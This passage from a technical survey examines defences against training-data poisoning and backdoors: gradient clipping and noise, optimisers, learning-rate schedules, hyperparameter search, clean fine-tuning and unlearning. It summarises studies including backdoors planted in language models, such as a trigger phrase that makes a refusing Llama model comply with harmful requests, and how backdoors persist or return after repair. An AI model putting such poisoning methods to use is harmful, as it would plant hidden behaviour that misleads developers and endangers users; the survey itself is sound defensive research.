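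For neural networks, the loss of accuracy varied a lot. On Fashion-MNIST, clipping at C = 1 reduced the success rate of a single poisoned example to 1.33%, and the network lost 4% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping at C = 0.1 reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with added noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy. Neither CIFAR-10 result is a recovery, because the attack still worked on about one target in five and the network was much less accurate than a matched clean one.

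### Attacks that clipping did not stop

Clipping limits each example's influence but not the number of poisoned examples. When Hong and colleagues used clipping without noise on Purchase-100, an attacker with several poisoned examples succeeded at least 94.67% of the time at every clipping level. Tighter clipping only raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43.

Adding noise made attacks less likely to succeed, but the amounts that stopped most or all of them also removed most of the models' accuracy. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, the success rate fell to 7.14% and the attacker needed 27.5 examples on average, but the logistic regression model lost 75% of its accuracy. With a noise multiplier of 1, every attack on a neural network trained on the same data failed, but the network lost 61% of its accuracy.

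Longer training should also weaken the protection that noise provides. Suppose that each batch includes n poisoned examples whose clipped gradients all have length C and point in the same direction. Leaving out the factor 1/B, their combined push over T steps is nCT. The noise has a random direction at each step and largely cancels, so in the direction of the push it adds up to only about σC√T. The ratio of push to noise is

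n√T / σ

and it doubles if the attacker doubles the poison or the developer trains four times as long. In practice, the clean examples push back and the poisoned gradients shrink as the model fits them, so the ratio will not grow indefinitely. But noise that hides a poisoned example over a few steps may not hide it over many epochs. Hong and colleagues did not vary the length of retraining, so this prediction is untested.

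DP-Adam reduced the damage from one availability attack but not from another. Hong and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell dresses from coats, and added poisoned examples equal to 40% of the clean ones. When the poison was randomly flipped labels, the model lost 2.8% of its accuracy with ordinary Adam and 1.1% with DP-Adam at C = 4. Under an optimised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, it lost 17.8% with ordinary Adam. Clipping did not reduce this loss, which rose to 21.7% with C = 2, and adding noise made no real difference.

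This attack used 4,320 poisoned examples, but 3,970 of them were copies of a single artificial "coat" and the other 350 were copies of two artificial "dresses". In a batch of 300 examples, about 86 would be poisoned, and most of these would have the same gradient, which would not happen with randomly flipped labels. Even if each poisoned gradient were clipped to the length of a clean one, more than a quarter of the gradients in the batch would still be poisoned, and most of those would point in the same direction. Hong and colleagues observed that the model first separated the artificial coats from the artificial dresses, and only then adjusted to the real clothes.

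Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic because its images do not look like clothes and because it exploits a weakness of linear models. A developer who searched for duplicates would also find it easily. But the attack shows that a limit on each example is not enough when many examples push in the same direction, which they can do without being identical.

### Newer optimisers

Most of these comparisons are several years old, and many developers now use other optimisers. AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, separately from the gradient. Muon rebalances the update to each matrix of parameters so that no single direction dominates it. Sharpness-aware training looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 tests of these three methods on poisoned data, although some may exist.

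*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) is the closest recent comparison of optimisers, but it concerns attacks on finished models. It tests them in adversarial training, where the developer alters the training images to fool the current network but keeps their correct labels. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that alter test images, networks trained with Muon were 46.71% accurate, against 44.11% for SGD and 42.47% for AdamW. These rankings may not carry over to poisoning, because the training labels were correct and the attacker acted only after training.

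Muon's effect on a backdoor is hard to predict. It strengthens weak directions in an update, which might help a network learn uncommon but useful features and so favour the clean task. But a trigger that appears in 1% of images is also an uncommon feature, so Muon might help the network learn that faster too.

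## Whether the learning rate and its schedule matter

Developers using SGD or Adam must also choose a learning rate and how it changes during training. Lower rates have weakened poison in some experiments and strengthened it in others, and simple models give a reason to expect each effect.

### Why a lower rate could help or hurt

When steps are small, a run's effective training time is the sum of the learning rates over all its steps, so halving the rate and doubling the number of steps gives nearly the same model. Lowering the rate without adding steps is therefore much like stopping early. The model does not learn the patterns that take longest, and rare patterns tend to be among these because they contribute little to the average gradient. As with early stopping, this helps only if the model learns the clean task faster than the poison.

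A schedule also changes the training time, if that is measured as the learning rate summed over epochs. If the rate is 0.1 for 50 epochs and 0.01 for another 50, the second half accounts for only about 9% of the total. On this view, cutting the rate late is close to ending the run, and it protects the model from anything it has not yet learned.

But the clock ignores what happens between one batch and the next. Suppose that a single poisoned image appears once per epoch of 391 steps. When it appears, it pushes a parameter up by 391 times the learning rate. At every step, the clean examples pull the parameter back towards zero by its current value times the learning rate. Once this cycle has settled down, the parameter has these values:

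| Learning rate | Just after the poisoned image | Half an epoch later | Just before its next appearance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.99 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1 |

The parameter's average is the same at both rates, as expected from the displacement formula, which doesn't include the learning rate. But at the higher rate, the model learns and forgets the poisoned image within each epoch. If the attack works whenever the parameter is above 0.7, it works for only about 44% of the epoch at the higher rate and for the whole epoch at the lower one. Lowering the rate late in training therefore lets the model retain rare examples that it previously kept forgetting.

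A high learning rate also prevents training from settling in steep minima. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from a minimum with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the parameters settle there only if ηλ is below 2. A rate of 0.1 rules out curvatures above 20, and cutting the rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200. If a network needs a minimum with curvature between 20 and 200 to memorise a few odd examples, it can memorise them only after the cut.

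Forgetting gives little protection against larger amounts of poison. With 1% poison and batches of 128, about 72% of batches contain at least one poisoned example, so there is little time for forgetting between them. Forgetting also requires clean examples that pull the parameter back, and no clean examples do this for the trigger-only parameter discussed earlier.

### Nine combinations of optimiser and schedule

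In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested how much the optimiser and learning-rate schedule matter when the attacker has altered every training image. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with three optimisers: plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam. They combined each optimiser with three schedules: a gradual decline along a cosine curve, a tenfold cut at epoch 50, and tenfold cuts at epochs 50 and 75.

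Their own poison adds a faint pattern in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of eight neighbouring values. The weights differ between classes, so the pattern reveals the label. A filter of only 3 × 3 pixels can detect it, so a convolutional network can learn it very easily. For comparison, they tested class-wise random noise (one pattern of random values per class) and several of the poisons described earlier.

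The paper gives only the mean and spread of the nine accuracies for each poison. If the spread is a standard deviation, no single combination can have scored more than √8 (about 2.83) standard deviations above the mean, because that is the maximum for any nine numbers. The last column gives this limit.

| Poison | Mean accuracy | Spread | Highest possible accuracy for one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
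| Autoregressive | 12.23% | 1.22 | 15.7% |
| Error-maximising | 16.6% | 2.8 | 24.5% |
| 16 colour regions | 18.73% | 5.52 | 34.3% |
| 4 colour regions | 22.89% | 7.6 | 44.4% |
| Error-minimising | 22.96% | 7.16 | 43.2% |
| Class-wise random noise | 33.39% | 31.24 | no useful limit |

The same network reached 93.62% on clean data in the study's main setup. For five of the six poisons, no combination of optimiser and schedule came within 49 points of that accuracy. For the autoregressive poison, the choice of combination made almost no difference.

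Random noise was different, with a mean accuracy of 33.39% and a spread of 31.24. Accuracy can't be negative, so at least one combination must have reached about 59% or more. Possibly no run had an accuracy near the mean. Six accuracies of 11% and three of 78% would give nearly the same mean and spread, as would seven of 17% and two of 91%.

The mean also doesn't show which setting helped. If three runs did well, they could be the three that used Adam, the three that used the cosine schedule, or three with nothing in common. Chance differences between runs may have contributed too. The study's main setup, which used SGD with momentum and one learning-rate cut at epoch 50, gave 18.45% with random noise, so at least one other combination probably did far better.

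Other results in the paper show that random noise is an unreliable poison. With it, a VGG-19 network still reached 81.98% accuracy and an EfficientNet reached 86.89%. When the researchers halved the size of the noise, the ResNet-18 reached 93.76%, about the same as on clean data. The noise may be only slightly easier to learn than the image content, so a small change in training could determine which one the network relies on. The autoregressive pattern is so much easier to learn that none of the nine combinations changed the outcome.

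### Searching for settings that resist a backdoor

The settings can matter more for backdoors, because most of the training data are clean. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that a backdoor's success depends on the fraction of poisoned data, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model, which the developer controls through the settings. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) used this dependence to search for better settings.

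Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured resistance by how much poison a backdoor needs. As the poison fraction rises from zero, attack success stays low, climbs steeply and then levels off. The resistance point is the poison fraction at the inflection point of this curve, where the climb begins to slow. In practice, they used the fraction at which attack success is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

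A developer does not know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the method uses a stand-in that is especially easy to learn. It covers 5% of each poisoned input with a random pattern and assigns the attacker's label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that real attackers have no reason to use a trigger this large, because a patch of similar size can fool an ordinary model without poisoning. They expect realistic backdoors to use smaller or more complicated triggers, which need more poisoned examples.

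The search has four steps:

1. Train 99 models without added poison and keep the settings with the best accuracy.
2. Train 27 models with those settings and between 0.001% and 1% stand-in poison, to find the resistance point.
3. Train 360 models with different settings and twice that amount of poison, looking for high accuracy on clean inputs and low attack success.
4. Choose a compromise between the two and measure its resistance point.

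To choose a compromise automatically, a developer can maximise

α · (clean accuracy) − (1 − α) · (attack success rate)

A developer who would give up three points of accuracy to reduce attack success by 100 points would set α at about 0.97.

The table shows how the resistance point changed for the stand-in backdoor. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, which the model sorts by whether the person is smiling. ImageNet is a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and RTE is a small text dataset. The last column gives the percentages as numbers of training examples.

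| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Gain | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4× | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9× | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3× | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5× | 51 → 128 |
| RTE | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9× | 10 → 39 |

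Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov summarise the gain as three to five times, although it was smaller on ImageNet. The new settings also helped against four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, which then needed 2.7 to 3.7 times as much poison. For example, the resistance point for a one-pixel trigger rose from 0.194% to 0.588%, or from 97 images to 294.

A higher resistance point does not make a model immune. By definition, the backdoor has about half of its full effect at that point, and an attacker can exceed it by adding more poisoned examples. Someone who controls 1% of CIFAR-10 has 500 images, about 31 times the improved threshold for the stand-in. The method also doesn't cover targeted attacks on a single photograph, which may need only one poisoned example. The claim that real backdoors are harder to learn than the stand-in is based on experiments, so a more efficient attack could disprove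 it.

Larger gains in resistance greatly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point by a factor of 9.3 lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it by a factor of 104 lowered accuracy by 42.4 points. Even the settings in the table with the smallest losses lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points, so none of them fully recovered the model.

### Which settings mattered

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also estimated how much of the variation in the CIFAR-10 results came from each setting on its own.

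| Setting | Importance for clean accuracy | Importance for the stand-in backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Label noise | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Batch size | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Optimiser | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gradient noise | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Schedule | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Label noise here means random label changes that the developer makes on purpose. The choice of optimiser had by far the largest effect on clean accuracy, but no single setting had a dominant effect on resistance to the backdoor. The values in the last column add up to only 0.37, which suggests that most of the variation came from combinations of settings. A developer who copied one value from a resistant configuration might therefore gain little.

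The importance scores do not show whether a high or a low learning rate was better. They are also weak evidence that schedules don't matter, because the search compared only three schedules in ten-epoch runs, and all three lower the rate over time. A constant rate, or a long final phase at a very low rate, could have a larger effect.

Another test supports the idea that resistant settings work by neglecting rare patterns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat photographs from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, and repeated the search. The more resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats. A network that ignores a few hundred unusual images may do so whether an attacker made them or they belong to an uncommon class, and average accuracy can hide the drop.

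### Lower rates in fine-tuning

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, on data that included poisoned examples. These examples taught the model to comply when a request ended with a trigger phrase. To test the effect of the learning rate, they made a single pass over 10,000 examples in each run, at a constant rate. The attack could reach a high success rate at a range of learning rates, but it needed more poisoned examples at lower ones.

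Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples through OpenAI's public service, which lets users scale the learning rate with a multiplier. The backdoor made the model answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success with a multiplier of 16, and 90 with a multiplier of 1.

Lowering the learning rate increased the number of poisoned examples the attack needed, but by less than the clock model predicts. If success depended only on the number of poisoned examples multiplied by the learning rate, cutting the rate to a sixteenth would have required 320 examples, but the attack needed only 90. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

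In another experiment, the learning rate made little difference. Souly and colleagues resumed pre-training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from three different stages, on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. The attack had a high success rate after about four batches at the lowest learning rate from the original schedule, and after roughly the same number at the rate originally used at each stage. Each batch had 1,024 examples, so even small updates to the model may have been enough to plant the backdoor.

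### Did the lower rate slow the legitimate task too?

Souly and colleagues report only attack success for the different learning rates, so it is unclear whether lower rates also slowed learning of the developer's intended task.

Their usual measure of clean behaviour would not settle this either. They kept only the harmful questions that Llama already refused, so a model trained with a learning rate of zero would still refuse them and would have no backdoor. That would look like a perfect defence even though the model had learned nothing. A better test would add a legitimate task that the model cannot yet do, train at each learning rate until the model reached the same score on that task, and compare how much poison the attack needed.

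### When the schedule protects against late poison

Souly and colleagues also compared a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with one that started at that value and fell linearly during fine-tuning. The two schedules gave similar results when they mixed the poisoned examples randomly into the data, even though the falling rate halves the total training time.

The schedule mattered much more when all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning. With a constant learning rate, 100 of them were enough for an effective attack. With the falling rate, poison at the end was much less effective, which Souly and colleagues attribute to the small weight updates at that stage.

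The steps are tiny by then. In a set of 10,000 examples, 100 poisoned requests and the 100 matching refusals that Souly and colleagues included fill the last 2% of the run. The average learning rate there is 1% of its starting value, compared with 50% for examples spread evenly through the run. In a set of 1,000, the same 200 examples fill the last fifth of the run, and the average rate is 10% of its starting value.

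If the learning rate falls during training, a developer could put data from a less trusted source at the end, where any poison would have little effect. But clean examples from that source would also have little effect, so leaving the source out might work as well. The schedule doesn't protect against poison spread through the whole dataset, which Souly and colleagues consider a more plausible case.

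### When a higher rate weakened the backdoor

Lachnit and Karame (2025) found the opposite effect in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their changes. An attacker who controls some participants can choose their training settings as well as their data.

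Lachnit and Karame noticed that earlier experiments with A3FL, a strong backdoor attack, had sharply lowered the honest participants' learning rate just as the attack began. They repeated the attack with the honest rate held at 0.02. After the attack ended, the backdoor's average success rate was about 42% lower, and the time it took to fall below 50% shrank by up to 79%, but accuracy on the main task fell by up to 9.7%. Tuning the honest participants' settings more carefully shortened that time by 98.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

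Part of the attack's apparent strength therefore came from the honest participants' low learning rate. This fits the forgetting example, in which clean data pull the parameters back faster when the steps are larger. But the honest participants in that study could take larger steps while the attacker's settings stayed the same. A single developer who trains on one mixed dataset has to use the same rate for clean and poisoned examples, so raising it strengthens the effect of both equally.

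After a model has been trained on poisoned data, developers can fine-tune it on clean data alone at a high learning rate. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) reports that this weakened backdoors in a text model, but *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes a backdoor that largely survived it.

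## Whether further training on clean data removes the poison

The pessimistic argument about a shifted minimum no longer applies when a developer continues to train a poisoned model on clean examples alone. If the clean loss C is strongly convex, as in penalised logistic regression, enough clean training removes all the damage, wherever the parameters start.

Undoing the damage may take much longer than causing it. In the earlier two-parameter example, the flat parameter approached its poisoned value of −0.68 at a rate of 0.0595, and most of that rate came from the poisoned examples. On clean data alone, it returns towards 1 at a rate of 0.01, about a sixth as fast.

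A neural network's loss on clean data has many minima, and a model at one of them can still contain a working backdoor.

### Zero clean loss with a working backdoor

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Its score for an image is

a · c + b · u

where c is the image's content, which is +1 or −1 and always equals the true label, and u is the strength of the trigger. Clean images have u = 0 and the attacker's images have u = 1. Suppose that poisoned training has produced a = 1 and b = 2. Every clean image then gets exactly the right score, so the clean loss is zero. An image with content −1 and the trigger gets −1 + 2 = +1, which is the attacker's label.

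On clean data, the gradient for b is the average of (score − label) · u. Both factors are zero on every clean image, so b never changes, whatever the learning rate or number of epochs.

Real images often resemble a trigger slightly. If the trigger is a white square in one corner, some clean photographs will have a bright corner. Suppose u varies randomly around zero on clean images, with a typical size of s, and is unrelated to the content. Each step of clean training then shrinks b by a fraction equal to s² times the learning rate, and the attack fails once b drops below 1.

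| Typical trigger strength in clean images (s) | Clean loss before further training | Steps until the attack fails, learning rate 0.001 | Steps until the attack fails, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 6.9 million | 69,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 69,000 | 690 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 17,000 | 170 |

At 391 steps per epoch, 69,000 steps take 177 epochs and 690 steps take less than two. So the same clean data can seem useless or highly effective, depending on the learning rate.

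### Image backdoors that clean training disabled

The most favourable results come from Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. They divided each dataset into a large part that the attacker had poisoned and a smaller clean part, which represented a developer's own curated data. Excluding validation images, the clean part had about 7,600 training images for CIFAR-10 and 645 for Flowers, a set of photographs of five kinds of flower. In the larger part, the attacker replaced 10% of the images in one class, or about 1% of all the images in that part for CIFAR-10 and 2% for Flowers.

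Truong and colleagues started with publicly available pre-trained weights. They trained the networks on the poisoned part until validation accuracy stopped improving, then on the clean part for a fixed number of epochs, described only as "just a few". The table gives attack success rates before and after the clean training for two of the three architectures.

| Network and data | Fixed black square | Randomly placed square | Sine-wave pattern | Low-variance pattern |
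|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 74% → 4% | 61% → 4% | 90% → 6% | 55% → 5% |
| NasNet, CIFAR-10 | 74% → 9% | 53% → 8% | 63% → 8% | 6% → 2% |
| ResNet-50, Flowers | 75% → 8% | 64% → 9% | 24% → 6% | 26% → 5% |
| NasNet, Flowers | 65% → 18% | 58% → 14% | 18% → 6% | 6% → 4% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed the same or rose slightly. The table has no attack success rates for matched clean models, so it does not show whether the backdoors were completely gone. Ordinary errors give a rough estimate of those missing rates. NasNet misclassified about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and if the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get 0.8%. The attack success rates of 8% and 9% that remained for three of the triggers are about ten times that. For ResNet-50, the same calculation gives 2.9%, much closer to the 4% to 6% that remained.

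The two-weight model does not explain the result for the low-variance trigger. Truong and colleagues built this trigger from the directions in which the dataset's images vary least, so s is small and clean training should hardly affect it. Yet clean training cut its success rate on ResNet-50 from 55% to 5%. A deep network probably uses some of the same parameters for the trigger and for ordinary image content, so clean training can disrupt the backdoor even if clean images contain almost none of the trigger. However, clean training did not always remove the backdoor when Truong and colleagues made whole-image patterns more opaque.

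### Ordinary and high learning rates

A later study, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022), found much more persistent backdoors. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data and trained their image classifiers for 200 epochs. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, at the original learning rate, with a schedule they call super-fine-tuning. For about the first ten epochs of this schedule, the learning rate repeatedly rises from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After that, it moves between 0.0003 and 0.001. The high rates are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the low rates to preserve its accuracy.

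The experiments covered three situations. In the first, a developer adapts a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into features, to a new task. In the second, the developer does the same with a backdoored classifier. In the third, the developer keeps the classifier on its original task and fine-tunes it on a clean version of the original training set.

| Situation and attack | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After super-fine-tuning |
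|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new task (BadEncoder) | 99.8% | 12.7% after 1 epoch | not needed |
| Classifier, new task (BadNets) | 94.5% | 22.1% after 100 epochs | 9.6% within 3 epochs |
| Classifier, same task (Blended) | 99.8% | 97.8% after 100 epochs | 8.1% |

BadNets uses a visible patch as its trigger, while Blended mixes a faint pattern into the image. After super-fine-tuning, the classifier in the last row had a clean accuracy of about 93.7%.

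Ordinary fine-tuning did worst at removing the poison when the task stayed the same. The likely reason is that, under the gradient formula, the size of a clean gradient depends on the model's errors on clean images. A new task has new labels, so the model starts with large errors and its parameters have to move a long way. A model that continues with its original task already has a low loss on clean data, so its parameters barely move at a low learning rate.

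Truong and colleagues also kept the same task, yet their backdoors disappeared after a few epochs. Compared with Sha and colleagues, they used about a tenth as much poison and trained ResNet-50 on poisoned data for about 15 epochs on average, rather than 200. Their backdoors may therefore have been weaker from the start, though neither study isolates the effects of these differences.

### Slow decline in a language model

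Souly and colleagues tested whether clean data would remove a backdoor from a language model. They resumed pre-training Pythia from its halfway point and added poisoned examples that taught it to switch to German after a trigger. They varied how many batches contained poison and how much each of those contained. Once the attack worked almost every time, they removed the poison and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

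The attack success rate fell slowly during the clean phase, which was several times longer than the 100 to 300 steps of poisoned training that had planted the backdoor. This is consistent with the asymmetry in the two-parameter example.

The speed of the decline also depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches, even though all the attacks were about equally successful when clean training began. In one of the three configurations, attack success fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no general rule from three configurations. Their results show that two backdoors with the same attack success rate can respond differently to the same clean training, so a developer can't use that rate to predict how long removal will take.

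Backdoors in language-model agents can also persist through further training on clean data. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that such training made the attack succeed less often but did not eliminate it.

### Clean training against three kinds of poison

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch. One of the simplest is to continue training on the remaining data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested this and seven other methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real developer would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this meant ten epochs after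 an original run of 100.

Further training on clean data repaired most of the damage from an availability attack that used gradient cancelling, Lu and colleagues' method for holding a model at a chosen bad set of parameters.

| Poisoned images | Accuracy before | After 2 clean epochs | After 10 clean epochs | Comparison model retrained without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 83.67% | 87.71% | 89.24% |
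| 1,000 | 77.20% | 84.34% | 87.57% | 89.24% |
| 1,250 | 69.62% | 83.48% | 86.69% | 89.24% |

With 1,250 poisoned images, clean training closed 87% of the gap to the retrained model, and four fifths of that improvement came in the first two epochs. A gap of 2.55 points remained at the end, though accuracy was still rising slowly.

The result depended on which parameters the developer trained. When Pawelczyk and colleagues updated only the last layers on the same clean data, accuracy with 1,250 poisoned images was 63.80% after ten epochs, lower than before the repair. Training only the last layer gave much of the benefit of longer training in Stephenson and Lee's experiments with random label noise, but updating only the last layers did not repair this crafted poison.

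Clean training typically failed to undo a targeted attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Witches' Brew to poison 750 CIFAR-10 images, and the target images stayed misclassified too often even though accuracy on other test images was close to that of a retrained model. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Poisoned reviews taught it to give the attacker's answer when a review contained a certain word, and none of the methods they tried on it removed this behaviour.

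The researchers also designed a poison that does no noticeable harm. They added random noise to 1.5% of the training examples, kept a record of the noise, and later checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with it. If the examples had left no trace, the correlation would be zero on average. Further training on clean data usually failed this test too. A model with such a trace could still count as recovered, but the test can detect influence that accuracy and attack success do not show.

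Other unlearning methods have had mixed results too. *MUBox* (2025) compares several on a ResNet-18 after the developer has identified the poisoned examples, and finds that their success varies considerably with the type of attack and its settings. With label flips, for example, one method worked for 2,500 poisoned images but lost test accuracy with 5,000.

### Backdoors that came back

A backdoor can remain after clean training even when the attack success rate is low. In the two-weight model, a small drop in b from 1.1 to 0.9 takes the attack from always working to never working. Suppose new poisoned examples then close the gap between b and 2 by a fixed fraction each step, while the other weight stays fixed. A clean model, which starts at b = 0, takes about seven times as long to pass 1 as the model that starts at 0.9.

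Sha and colleagues measured this difference. After fine-tuning had reduced the success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%, they retrained the model on data with 10% poison. The backdoor's success rate returned to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar rate. With 1% poison, models treated with various defences needed three to six epochs to exceed the rate a clean model reached after 15.

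The difference was small for super-fine-tuning when there was very little new poison. With 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time after three epochs on a super-fine-tuned model, but 76.3% of the time on a model repaired with Anti-Backdoor Learning. That method tries to isolate poisoned examples during training and break their link with the attacker's label.

Researchers have since begun to test for leftover backdoors by retraining models for five epochs on data that includes some poison. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) introduced this test and reports that apparently repaired models quickly regained their backdoors, while clean models did not acquire them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the test to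 three repair methods, which reconstruct the trigger, remove suspicious neurons or train on altered images, and attack success rose above 80% in most cases.

An attacker who can no longer influence the training data could not do this retraining, but the same test shows that the repaired models still contain something clean models lack. The 2024 paper also describes an attack that exploits these remnants without retraining. The attacker queries the finished model repeatedly to find small changes to individual images that bring back the backdoor's behaviour.

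### Forgetting and overlapping gradients

Zhu and colleagues explain these remnants with a theory of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network learns a new task. Forgetting is usually a problem, but here the developer wants the network to forget only the backdoor.

Their analysis approximates a network by its behaviour for small parameter changes. If further training moves the parameters from θ to θ′, the output for an image x changes by about

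f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x) · (θ′ − θ)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly each parameter affects that output. Training on clean images moves the parameters along a combination of the clean images' own gradients. If the gradient for an image with the trigger is at right angles to all of these, the formula gives zero, and the model keeps assigning the attacker's label. Clean training can change a backdoor only as far as the two sets of gradients overlap.

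Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the gradients for the clean task and the backdoor tend to be at right angles. They use this finding to derive two conditions for complete removal. The gradients of the repair data should be parallel to the parameter change that the backdoor caused, so that training can reverse it. They should also be at right angles to what the network learned from clean data, so that training does not damage it. An ordinary clean dataset meets neither condition well, because its gradients lie mostly in the directions of the clean task.

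Pawelczyk and colleagues independently suggest that poison moves a model at right angles to clean gradients, a pattern they found in a simple linear regression. They also suggest that poison moves a model too far for a short repair to reverse. In logistic regression, poisoned examples moved the parameters much further than the same share of random clean examples. But availability poison also caused a large shift, and clean training undid most of its damage, so distance alone doesn't explain their main results. Availability poison raises the clean loss, so clean gradients point towards a repair, whereas a successful targeted attack hardly affects the clean loss.

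The theory's formula holds only while the gradients stay roughly constant, and a learning rate of 0.1 may change them substantially. This could be why super-fine-tuning removed backdoors that low learning rates left in place. The theory is also limited because the backdoor and clean-task gradients only tend to be at right angles. Some attacks use triggers whose gradients overlap with those of the clean task, and Zhu and colleagues note that it is then hard for repair methods to weaken the backdoor without losing accuracy.

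### Blurred images and critical periods

Clean training can also fail to restore accuracy if the early training data lacked information the network needed. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image networks on blurred photographs and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never became as accurate as those trained on sharp images from the start. The lasting loss depended on when the blur began and how long it continued. Turning the photographs upside down caused no lasting loss, so the change of data alone did not explain the damage. Achille and colleagues argue that networks form their basic connections early in training and become less able to reorganise them later.

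Blur resembles the availability attacks in which an attacker alters every training image. In both cases, the network can fit the training images without learning fine details that it will need for clean ones. If those attacks also have a critical period, a developer who discovers the poison late may do better to restart training than to continue from the damaged model.

Blur only weakly resembles other poison. It has no target and does not connect a pattern with a wrong label. When 1% of the images carry a backdoor, the network still learns details normally from the intact 99%. The blur experiments therefore give no reason to expect that a backdoor will survive clean training. They also do not explain the 2.55-point gap in Pawelczyk and colleagues' availability test, which may just reflect the limit of ten epochs.

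### What removal depends on

The amount of clean data limits how much of a backdoor training can reach. Take a linear model with d weights that fits the clean task exactly, apart from an added response to a trigger. Gradient descent changes its weights only along the directions of the training examples. If the developer trains to convergence on n clean examples in random directions, with n smaller than d, the average share of the trigger response that remains is

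1 − n/d

If a model has 1,000 weights and is trained on 100 clean examples, 90% of the poison remains however long training continues. Real images share many directions, so this calculation does not apply directly to neural networks, but it shows why more epochs on a small clean set can't always replace more data.

Sha and colleagues tested super-fine-tuning against the Blended backdoor in CIFAR-10 with different amounts of clean data. With 10,000 images, or 20% of the clean training set, attack success fell to 4.4%. With 5,000 images, or 10%, it remained at 95.4%. The second model may have had too few steps at a high learning rate, rather than too little data, because a smaller dataset has fewer steps per epoch. If the batch size was still 256, the ten epochs with high learning rates contained about 400 steps with 10,000 images and 200 with 5,000.

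Their next experiment supports this. Still using 10% of the data, they raised the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3, which removed almost all the backdoors. On CIFAR-100, for example, the success rate of Blended fell from 98.8% to 0.4%. If the rate averages half its peak, the learning rates in the first phase add up to about 10 in the failed CIFAR-10 run, 20 in the run with twice the data and 30 in the run with the higher peak. The higher peak also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

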